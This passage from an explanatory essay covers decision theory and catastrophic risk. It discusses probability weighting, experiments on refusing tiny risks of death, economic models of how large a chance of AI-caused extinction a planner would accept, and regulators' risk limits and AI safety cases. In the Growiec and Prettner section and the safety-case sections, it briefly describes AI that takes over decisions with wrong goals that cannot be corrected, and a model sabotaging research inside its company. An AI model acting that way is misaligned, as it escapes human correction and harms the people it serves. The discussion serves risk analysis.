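Chichilnisky and Eisenberger acknowledge that the choice of weight is "somewhat subjective". They also try a weight of one half, which makes extinction count for $300 trillion, but reject spending that much because it would leave no resources for anything else. They instead recommend spending as much as we can usefully turn into better protection, perhaps $30 million a year. This is sensible advice, but it comes from asking what the money can achieve rather than from the criterion.

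The money can usually make extinction less likely but not impossible, so it doesn't change the worst-case term. A defence system that stopped 99 per cent of large asteroids, for example, would still leave extinction possible. The other term would include the reduction in risk, but multiplied by λ, which is less than one. Such a system is therefore worth slightly less under this criterion than under expected utility theory, and the same is true of any AI policy that makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

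## Do fear and distorted probabilities explain the refusals?

Chichilnisky's worst-case term gives a catastrophe the same weight however improbable it is. Economists and psychologists who study how people choose usually assume instead that the weight shrinks as the probability does, but more slowly. If a one-in-a-billion chance feels more like one in fifty, it is not surprising that people turn down the pill.

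### Decision weights

In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, people replace probabilities with decision weights. A weighting function w rises from 0 for impossible events to 1 for certain ones. For the pill, with A and C again standing for living with the prize and dying, and q for the chance of death,

value = [1 − w(q)]·u(A) + w(q)·u(C)

If w(q) equals q, this is expected utility. In a gamble with more than two outcomes, the person applies w to the chance of getting a given outcome or a worse one, rather than to each outcome's probability separately. This keeps the theory consistent with dominance.

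Under prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people also judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, and losses matter more to them. In the 1992 version of the theory, they estimated that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

Suppose dying is as bad as losing $5 million, and every dollar of a $220,000 prize counts the same. Under rank-dependent utility, a person refuses the pill if

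w·5,000,000 > (1 − w)·220,000

so the weight on death must be above 4.2 per cent. Under prospect theory the loss counts 2.25 times as much, and a weight of about 2 per cent is enough. The refuser has to treat one lethal pill in a billion like one in 24, or one in 51.

Several researchers have estimated weighting functions. Tversky and Kahneman's function for losses is

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69

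The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another in 1998:

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α], with α often set at 0.65

Cooper and colleagues use a third, from a 1999 study in which Richard Gonzalez and George Wu fitted each participant separately:

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

The median participant had δ = 0.77 and γ = 0.44, and the one who exaggerated small chances most had δ = 1.19 and γ = 0.27. If we apply all of these to the pill, without loss aversion, we get the following:

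| Weighting function | Weight on one in a billion | Smallest payment for the pill |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected utility) | 0.0000001% | $0.005 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.00006% | $3 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, median participant | 0.008% | $420 |
| Prelec | 0.08% | $3,800 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, most extreme participant | 0.44% | $22,000 |

These exaggerations range from about 600 times to over four million times the true chance, and none is enough to explain the refusals. Loss aversion would raise the last dollar figure only to about $50,000.

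Curved utility helps a little in explaining the refusals. For someone with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 10, the whole prize is worth only about $11,000, measured by what an extra dollar is worth to them now, so a weight of 0.22 per cent would justify refusing. Gonzalez and Wu's most extreme participant would refuse, but someone with Prelec's function would not.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends a related theory as an account of rational choice, not of human error. A person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting it:

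value = u(C) + r(1 − q)·[u(A) − u(C)]

With r(p) = p², a common way to model a cautious person, the weight on death is 1 − (1 − q)², or almost exactly 2q, so the pill's price doubles from half a cent to a cent. For the weight to reach 4.2 per cent, the exponent would have to be about 43 million instead of 2. A person with that exponent would pay almost nothing for a 999,999 in a million chance of winning a prize.

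### How far can we trust the weights?

Nobody fitted these functions to chances close to one in a billion. Cooper and colleagues found no study that had measured weights for probabilities below 1 per cent, which is ten million times larger than one in a billion. At 1 per cent, Tversky and Kahneman's function gives a weight of 4.0 per cent and Prelec's gives 6.7 per cent. At one in a billion, their weights differ by a factor of more than 1,200, so the table mostly shows how the formulas behave outside the range of the data.

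People may not follow any smooth curve at very small probabilities. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), they seem either to round such probabilities down to zero or to overweight them greatly. Rounding down appears to be common when only money is at stake. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (Mankaï, Marchand and Le, 2024) pooled 38 studies and found that people would pay 87 per cent of the expected loss on average for insurance. Someone who overweighted the chance of a loss should normally offer more than 100 per cent. But offers were higher relative to the expected loss when probabilities were very small, and the analysis left out risks to health and life.

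Even if we knew the right curve, it couldn't reconcile the refusals with ordinary prices for risk. Economists get values of life like $5 million from choices about much larger risks, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. A person who values their life at $5 million would want $500 to take that risk, and the $500 already includes any distortion of the probability. Since w never falls as the probability rises, one in a billion can't get more weight than one in 10,000, so the person should take the pill for $500 or less. They would ask for about $26 with Prelec's function and about 18 cents with Tversky and Kahneman's.

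The dominance argument applies here too. Someone who refuses the pill and has a single weighting function must also turn down $220,000 for every larger chance of death, so they can't justify driving for ice cream. To explain why people refuse the pill but make the drive, we need weights that change from one decision to the next, for example because one kind of death is more frightening than another.

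### Forty years in a locked room

Chanel and Chichilnisky designed their detention experiment to see whether people's choices change when an outcome becomes catastrophic. They asked 50 graduate students to imagine that kidnappers would lock them up alone with nothing to do, but would let them choose between gambles over how long the detention would last. Each student received €15, whatever they answered.

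The students began with two gambles. One carried a one-third chance of three months and a two-thirds chance of two months. The other carried a one-third chance of x months and a two-thirds chance of one month. Each student chose the x that made the gambles equally good, replaced the three months with that answer, and repeated the exercise until there were six answers. Because the odds never changed, any distortion of them affected every step equally, so the six answers were evenly spaced in utility. A student who found every month equally bad and did not distort the odds would answer 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 months.

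The researchers then measured decision weights by asking each student what chance of their longest detention, with three months otherwise, would be as bad as a medium detention for certain. For the student in the example, a one-half chance of 15 months, with three months otherwise, is as bad as nine months for certain.

Then the students opened an envelope, and many of them exclaimed under their breath. The longest detention was now 40 years, or 480 months. The question was what chance of 480 months, with three months otherwise, would be as bad as the third length on their own list. For the example student, that length is nine months, which is six more than three, while 480 is 477 more than three, so the answer should be 6/477, or about 1.26 per cent.

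Chanel and Chichilnisky excluded eight people whose earlier answers were inconsistent. The other 42 divided as follows:

- 17 gave an answer within a factor of five of the prediction.
- 19 accepted less than a fifth of the predicted chance. Ten of them wrote zero, and nine gave chances between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, where the predictions ran from 0.7 to 2.1 per cent.
- Six accepted more than five times the predicted chance. Their answers ranged from 5 to 50 per cent.

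In their conclusion, Chanel and Chichilnisky count three of those six students as consistent after all, because they had underweighted small chances earlier. That leaves 22 who departed from the theory, or 52 per cent of the 42 people analysed, not of all 50.

The theory in question is broader than expected utility, because Chanel and Chichilnisky include rank-dependent utility in the same framework. Before the 40 years appeared, only five of the 42 students weighted probabilities as expected utility theory requires. The rest didn't share one bias, since 19 gave probabilities up to one half too much weight and 17 gave them too little.

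The tolerance band's width matters less than it seems to, since widening it from a factor of five to a factor of ten would reclassify only two people. The prediction is weaker, because it assumes that each extra month is as bad as the last, from about a year to 40 years. But 40 years would deprive a student of their career, their chance of a family and most of their remaining life. If that were 13 times as bad as the straight line implies, 1 in 1,000 would be the correct answer for the example student. An answer of 1 in 100,000 is harder to explain this way, because 40 years would have to be about 1,260 times as bad.

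Ordinary probability weighting could explain much of the rest. If the example student had Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, the right answer would be about 0.18 per cent, and with Prelec's it would be about 0.006 per cent. Both are below the cutoff of 0.25 per cent, so people who followed rank-dependent utility exactly could count as violating it. Chanel and Chichilnisky say they allowed for this for the six of the nine students who had overweighted small chances. But the smallest weight they measured was one sixth, so they had to guess how those students would weight a chance of 1 per cent.

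The ten zeros are better evidence. Taken literally, they make no sense, because a gamble with no chance of 40 years is just three months for certain, and these students had called the gamble as bad as a detention of between 4.5 and 18 months. More likely, the students wouldn't accept any chance of 40 years and had no other way to express that on the form. Some may have been rounding, although the questionnaire included a scale of risks down to one in ten billion. Nobody asked the students whether they would accept a one-in-ten-billion chance of 40 years.

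Chanel and Chichilnisky claim that Chichilnisky's criterion explains every answer. Its fixed charge can explain the zeros, but extra weight on the worst outcome only makes people more cautious, so it can't explain why someone would accept a 50 per cent chance of 40 years. One student's account sounds more like panic than like the use of any criterion. The student reported being "completely terrified" and choosing 100 per cent, then zero, before losing all certainty about what to do.

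### Risk as feeling

Fear might explain why the weights change. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people both judge danger and feel it, and that they often act on the feeling when the two conflict. Feelings depend on how vividly someone can picture the outcome and hardly at all on its probability. The paper notes that many people fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but have little fear of car accidents.

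This could explain why someone would refuse the pill and still drive for ice cream. *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) illustrates the same idea with a car. People picture a safe car if the chance of a crash is zero and a wreck if it is any higher, so they picture much the same thing at 10 per cent as at 20 per cent.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, call the result probability neglect. In an experiment they describe, the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people would pay about 18 times as much to avoid the 99 per cent chance as to avoid the 1 per cent chance.

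They also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. These are the average answers at Harvard:

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

Students who read a plain description of the cancer would pay about four times as much to avoid a tenfold larger risk. Those who read how it "eats away at the internal organs" would pay almost the same to avoid either risk. Most of the groups had fewer than 20 people, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

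The dollar amounts are a problem for anyone who wants to explain the pill this way. If students would still pay about $200 to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, they would be valuing each case of cancer at $200 billion. Refusing the pill implies a price about a thousand times higher. Neglecting the probability explains why a price doesn't fall with the risk, but the price also has to be very high to begin with. (The form's highest option was "$800 or more", and what people can pay limits their answers, which isn't true of what they can demand.)

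*How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) compared probability neglect directly with distorted probability weights. In the study, 82 students said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia and memory loss. They then chose between pairs of medicines that might cause those side effects, and between pairs of gambles that might cost them the sums they had named. If only those sums mattered, the two sets of choices should have agreed, but they did so only 55 per cent of the time.

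In choices about money, prospect theory best described 95 per cent of one group, and nobody in the group followed the minimax rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the odds. When the choices were about medicines, 31 per cent of the same group followed that rule, 29 per cent fitted prospect theory, and neither model described the other 40 per cent. Someone who applied the minimax rule to the pill, and thought of staying at home as safe, would refuse the pill for any prize and at any odds.

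Suter and colleagues also fitted probability weighting functions to the choices. With the average parameter values for medicines, a one-in-a-billion chance would get a weight of about 0.5 per cent, too little to explain a refusal. With the values for the most upsetting side effects, it would get 9.5 per cent, more than enough to explain one. But that second curve also gives a three-in-1,000 chance, about the smallest in the experiment, a weight of 74 per cent. One of its parameters hit the upper limit set by the fitting procedure, so the curve is very unreliable for the pill.

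More recent evidence suggests that most people don't ignore the odds altogether, at least when they can look them up. In *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, participants could look up vaccines' possible side effects and their probabilities before deciding. They looked at a side effect without checking its probability in only 9 to 15 per cent of decisions, depending on their attitude to vaccination. In *Money does not stink*, people who gambled with unpleasant smells were less sensitive to probabilities than people who gambled with money, but still responded to them.

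Neither survey measured fear, so it is also unclear how much an imaginary pill in an e-mail frightened Chanel's colleagues. Most of those who answered twice gave the same answer 11 years apart, which would be surprising if a passing emotion decided it, though perhaps the same picture came to mind both times.

### Tsunami warnings and land prices

The economist Hayato Nakanishi looked for the effect of fear in a real market. His *Quasi-experimental evidence for the importance of accounting for fear* (2017) followed a chapter, *How the Change of Risk Announcement on Catastrophic Disaster Affects Property Prices?* (2016), on Japanese government reports about rare, catastrophic tsunamis. He compared changes in land prices in places that the reports affected with changes elsewhere over the same period. Prices fell in prefectures where the government updated its report after the 2011 earthquake,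 according to the summary in *The impact of Tsunamis on land appraisals* (Sato and Shiba, 2021).

Nakanishi argues that expected utility theory predicts no effect, because the probability of such a disaster is small enough to ignore. But under the theory, even small probabilities affect prices. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing a property's whole value should lower its price by about 3 per cent. Buyers may also have learned something about the danger from a new report, in which case fear isn't needed to explain a fall in prices.

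Some of these places also face considerable danger. Sato and Shiba cite an official estimate that a Nankai Trough earthquake has a 70 to 80 per cent chance of striking off southern Japan within 30 years, though the worst possible tsunami is less likely. In their study, land prices fell significantly at sites less than 3.6 metres above sea level and within 1.46 kilometres of the coast. Buyers who avoid the land most likely to flood are behaving much as expected utility theory predicts, and none of this evidence tests how people respond to chances anywhere near one in a billion.

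### Doubt, protest and the refusal to sell

Perhaps the refusers weighed the odds correctly but didn't believe them. That would take a lot of distrust for a hypothetical game. The arithmetic is the same as for decision weights. With a value of life of $5 million, a person would have to think that at least 4.2 per cent of the pills were lethal, or 42 million times the stated share. If they had $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2, about 1.4 per cent would be enough to justify refusing.

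Doubts about getting the prize explain the refusals even less well. The risk is worth only half a cent, so refusing would make sense only if the chance of getting the $220,000 were below one in 44 million.

Others may have refused because they objected to the question. Economists call this a protest answer. Someone who objects to putting a price on life is recorded as demanding a very high one. Chanel offered only yes and no, so a protest would look like any other refusal. Cooper and colleagues offered a "can't choose" option, and 17 per cent of their participants failed to complete at least one set of gambles. Some said they were uncomfortable with choices about death, while others wanted more context or disliked deciding for other people. Without the lethal gambles, the completion rate rose to 90 per cent. So discomfort with questions about death could explain why some people refused the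 pill, but probably not why half of Chanel's colleagues did.

Some shoppers rejected a slightly more dangerous insecticide at any discount, which suggests a broader explanation for the refusals: many people won't sell their safety at all. A general tendency to ask more for taking a risk than they would pay to avoid it isn't enough to explain the refusals, because even the highest ratio among the shoppers who named a price, 42 to 1, would raise the pill's price only from half a cent to 21 cents. People with a flat rule against taking money for a risk of death would refuse the pill at any odds, but they would still drive, because nobody pays them to take that risk.

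A rule of this kind, perhaps prompted by a vivid picture of dying, fits the refusals better than any fixed weighting function, but it doesn't fit the people who refused because the prize was too small. The surveys also can't show whether people follow the rule out of fear or principle.

One way to find out would be to ask how much you would pay for an antidote if you had already swallowed a pill from the pile by mistake. You should be willing to spend most of your savings if one in a billion feels like one in 24 to you, but you might not pay a dollar if you only object to selling your safety.

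## What chance of AI catastrophe would a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser accept?

Some economists treat advanced AI as a pill that all of humanity would swallow together, and that would either make people far richer or kill everyone. A planner who used expected utility theory to choose for humanity would usually accept a much larger chance of death than the one that half of Chanel's colleagues refused.

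### A tenfold rise in consumption

As an illustration, suppose AI will either multiply everyone's consumption by ten for good or kill everyone, and that without it consumption will stay as it is. Set today's consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at 0. The planner should accept a chance p of extinction if

(1 − p)·u(10) > u(1)

so the highest acceptable chance is 1 − u(1)/u(10).

We also need to know how much better it is to be alive than dead. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If we measure utility in units of today's consumption, u(1) is therefore 6.

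With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, so u(10) is about 8.3 and the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 28 per cent. With a relative risk aversion of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so u(10) is 6.9 and the highest acceptable chance is 13 per cent.

Making people even richer hardly changes the second figure, because utility can never exceed 7. For any relative risk aversion ρ above 1, the highest acceptable chance in return for unlimited consumption is

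1/(1 + 6(ρ − 1))

which is 14 per cent when ρ is 2, 8 per cent when it is 3, and still 1.8 per cent when it is 10. This is the same limit that stops people from playing Russian roulette for any prize, applied to everybody at once. To bring it down to one in a billion, ρ would have to be about 167 million.

Risk aversion lowers the acceptable chance here only because it makes extra wealth less valuable. The planner has no special dislike of extinction.

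### Jones's two models

In Jones's simpler model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by a proportion g each year and carries a chance δ of extinction each year. Write v(c) for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of running the AI is worth the risk as long as

δ·v(c) < g

As people get richer, v(c) rises above its starting value of 6, and eventually they have too much to lose.

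Jones considers growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, a figure he calls "completely made up". Society should then stop when v(c) reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, after which people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent chance of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having run a 4 per cent chance. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because v(c) starts at 6, and 2 per cent times 6 is more than 10 per cent.

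Jones's other model has a single moment of danger, when society adopts the AI. If people survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes unlimited at once. Without AI it grows by 2 per cent a year. These are the highest acceptable chances of extinction:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
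| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures for unlimited consumption are lower than in the illustration because people would have become richer anyway. With Jones's discount rate, accounting for that growth halves the acceptable chance at a relative risk aversion of 2 and cuts it to a third at 3. The acceptable chance would still not fall to one in a billion until relative risk aversion reached about 13,000.

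The last column shows what happens if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. After discounting, a life is then worth 67 years instead of 50. That would justify a 25 per cent chance of extinction even if AI did nothing for consumption. Risk aversion about money makes little difference to this result, because the ceiling on the value of extra wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life.

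The acceptable chance of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether AI would bring medical advances that people couldn't get more safely. If it wouldn't, the acceptable chance is at most about 7 per cent at a relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, even in return for unlimited consumption. Jones later cited a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

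### Paying to reduce the risk

Someone who would accept a gamble may still pay a lot to improve the odds. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of its income a purely selfish population should spend on making AI safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

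The answer also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. People should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, they should spend 29.5 per cent.

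These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even without counting the value of future generations.

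### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that far less risk is acceptable. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They consider an AI that takes over the world's main decisions. It may have the wrong goals from the start and kill everyone at once, or it may start with good goals that later go wrong and nobody can correct.

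They try four levels of risk aversion. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction if AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent. The last two columns were recalculated from their formulas.

| Relative risk aversion | Acceptable chance as published | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable chance if that value is 6 |
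|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 3 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

(One passage in the paper gives 0.0028 per cent instead of 0.28, but the paper's own table and summary have the larger figure.)

The published chances fall so steeply because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At a relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth 47,000 years of consumption, or almost $2 billion at Jones's figure of $40,000 a year. Similarly, more curvature in Blasco and Chichilnisky's utility functions gave people an absurd value of a statistical life. With Jones's value of life, Growiec and Prettner's model gives limits of several per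 cent or more.

The results for delayed extinction depend heavily on the discount rate. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 42 years after the takeover. At a relative risk aversion of 1.5, the wait must be at least 196 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 per cent of the value of the future, so this planner would also accept a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

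Even the planner with logarithmic utility, who would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction rather than go without AI, would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of it. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30 per cent growth consumption would return to its original level in about seven years.

### Whose risk aversion?

In all these models, humanity is as risk-averse as a typical person choosing between amounts of money. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows how people's attitudes to saving and investment relate to their attitudes to extinction, or how to combine the attitudes of different people.

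Even people with the same utility function would disagree if some were richer than others. In the illustration with a relative risk aversion of 2, someone with average US consumption would accept a 14 per cent chance of death for unlimited wealth. Someone with half as much would accept 29 per cent, and someone with twice as much only 7 per cent. The leaders of AI companies are very rich, so on this model they should be unusually cautious. Growiec and Prettner think their public statements and careers suggest the opposite. (Whether they may impose the gamble on everyone else is a separate question.)

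The models also leave out the difference between many separate deaths and the end of humanity. Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. In the illustration, a planner who would accept a 13 per cent chance of extinction would therefore also agree to kill about a billion people to make the rest ten times richer. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. Someone who rejects it and thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves should set a lower limit than these models give.

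Catastrophes that leave survivors are harder to model. For a tenfold gain in consumption, the planner with a relative risk aversion of 2 would accept a 47 per cent chance of consumption halving permanently. The planner would accept only a 9 per cent chance of a permanent 90 per cent fall, which is lower than the chance of extinction they would accept. This is because u(c) = 7 − 1/c is negative below a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so the function rates life below that level as worse than death. A large part of the world's population lives on less than that, and it would be absurd to conclude that they would be better off dead. The function may work for comparing today's Americans with richer ones, but we shouldn't use it for a collapse into poverty.

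### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would end ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if

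(1 − p)·1,400 > 40

or if the chance p of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die anyway.

The 97 per cent is a break-even point for average life expectancy, and it changes a great deal under other assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 per cent. If we keep the 1,400 years but discount future years at 3 per cent, it falls to 44 per cent, because 1,400 years are then worth less than twice as much as 40 years.

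Bostrom also allows for risk aversion about length of life, using a CRRA function with a coefficient of 0.26, which he calls typical of the health-economics literature. He notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Someone with this coefficient would also refuse, but would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, and a 93 per cent chance of immediate death to extend it from 40 years to 1,400. Many people are surely more cautious.

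### Counting future generations

Counting future people doesn't necessarily lower the acceptable chance of catastrophe. In Jones's simpler model, a larger population has more to lose from extinction but also more to gain from AI, so population size cancels out. Future generations do affect the acceptable chance when they would have become rich without AI.

Suppose, in the illustration with a relative risk aversion of 2, that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI until it was ten times today's level. This would take 115 years, so all AI does is make people rich sooner. The extra utility over those 115 years is worth about as much as 4.9 years at the higher level of consumption. If humanity would otherwise survive for N years with a constant population, and we give every year equal weight, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is about 4.9/N:

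| Humanity's remaining future | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.5% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 200,000 |
| 5 billion years | 1 in a billion |

So a planner with ordinary risk aversion can arrive at a limit of one in a billion by giving full weight to billions of future years.

Jones finds the same pattern. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable chance of extinction, even in return for unlimited consumption. But if AI also halves mortality, a discount rate close to zero raises the chance his planner would accept, to 91 per cent at a relative risk aversion of 2. With fewer deaths and the same birth rate, the population grows faster forever, and almost all the value lies in the extra people. This result assumes that the same medical advances would never happen without AI. If AI only brought them forward, their benefit would also be small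 compared with the value of a very long future.

Other dangers may make that future shorter. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. For a population of constant size that cares equally about all generations, the model's discount rate is the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and the acceptable risk from AI in the illustration is about 0.5 per cent. The paradox in the title is that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to invest in preventing it, because they expect a shorter future.

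### Waiting for safer AI

These limits assume that the only alternative to having AI now is never having it. If waiting makes AI safer, the planner may do better to wait even when the risk is below these limits.

Suppose safety research reduces the chance p of catastrophe by a proportion r each year, while people die of other causes at a rate m. Waiting another year improves the chance of a successful launch by about r·p. It costs about m·(1 − p), because some people who would have benefited die first. The planner should stop waiting when the two are equal, which happens at

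p = m/(m + r)

Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of 40 years, which makes m 2.5 per cent. If r is 10 per cent and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the planner should wait about nine years and launch when the risk reaches 20 per cent. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is also mostly less than ten years.

If new people can replace those who die, and only the survival of humanity matters, m becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the planner should wait about 62 years, until the risk from AI falls to 0.1 per cent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a similar trade-off and was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". He adds that selfish people should accept even larger risks, since they have less time to wait.

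The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects. Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

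All of this depends on r, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original pace, arriving at most a year late, the chance falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is considerably less productive than the scenario's central estimate. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

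A longer delay could reduce the risk further. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing companies take the same 18 months and face the same 75 per cent risk. If they all kept to the pace that was best for them jointly, development would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 per cent. This is the only one of the three risks below the 4.9 per cent that Jones's planner would accept for 10 per cent growth at a relative risk aversion of 2.

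## How do AI developers and regulators decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable?

The planners in the last section would accept a several per cent chance of extinction for a large enough gain. Nuclear power and aviation regulators use far lower limits. AI companies mostly decide which abilities in a model require stronger safeguards, without setting a limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

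### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI with two industries with numerical risk limits. For UK nuclear plants, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2020) calls a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". For US aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (1988) allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. If such a failure always killed everyone on board, an hour of flight at that limit would be as dangerous as taking one of Chanel's pills.

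The two industries' limits are closer than they look. A plane that flew nonstop for a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure, which is between the two nuclear figures.

Between those two figures, a plant's operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost too much for the safety it brings. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 people nearby to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, and a new filter would halve that risk. The filter would prevent 0.005 deaths a year on average, worth about $71,000 at the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. The operator should clearly install it if it costs $20,000 a year, even though the risk is already a tenth of the upper limit, but can reasonably do without it if it costs $50 million a year.

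The ALARP range works much like the cost-benefit models in the last section, but the upper limit does not. A planner who maximised expected utility would set no fixed upper limit, because the acceptable risk would depend on the benefit.

*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, looks at nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies must then show that their products are safe enough.

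### Where a threshold enters a safety case

Developers can demonstrate this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent reviewer checks it, and the company's board or a regulator uses it to make the decision.

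A risk threshold belongs in the objectives, because it defines "safe enough". Suppose the objective is to keep the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. The developer lists three ways a catastrophe could happen: a terrorist uses the model to make a biological weapon, a hostile state steals it, or the model sabotages the company. If the developer splits the total equally among them, it has to argue that the chance of a catastrophe from each is below 1 in 30,000 a year.

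*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arguments that a model is safe: it isn't able to cause the harm, safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests in *Safety cases at AISI* that evidence could include a well-motivated team of testers failing to break the safeguards. The Institute supports safety cases, which combine such arguments and evidence, but thinks the science of AI safety is too young for full ones.

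Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. The UK introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and safety engineers now expect a case to cover a system from its design until it goes out of use. AI researchers, however, have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not because they pass tests without crashing. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies what the company already planned to do.

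This criticism is especially strong for AI because a model can be dangerous before its release. It could sabotage research inside the company, or somebody could steal it. A safety case that covers only the period from release onward would miss both risks.

### Capability thresholds

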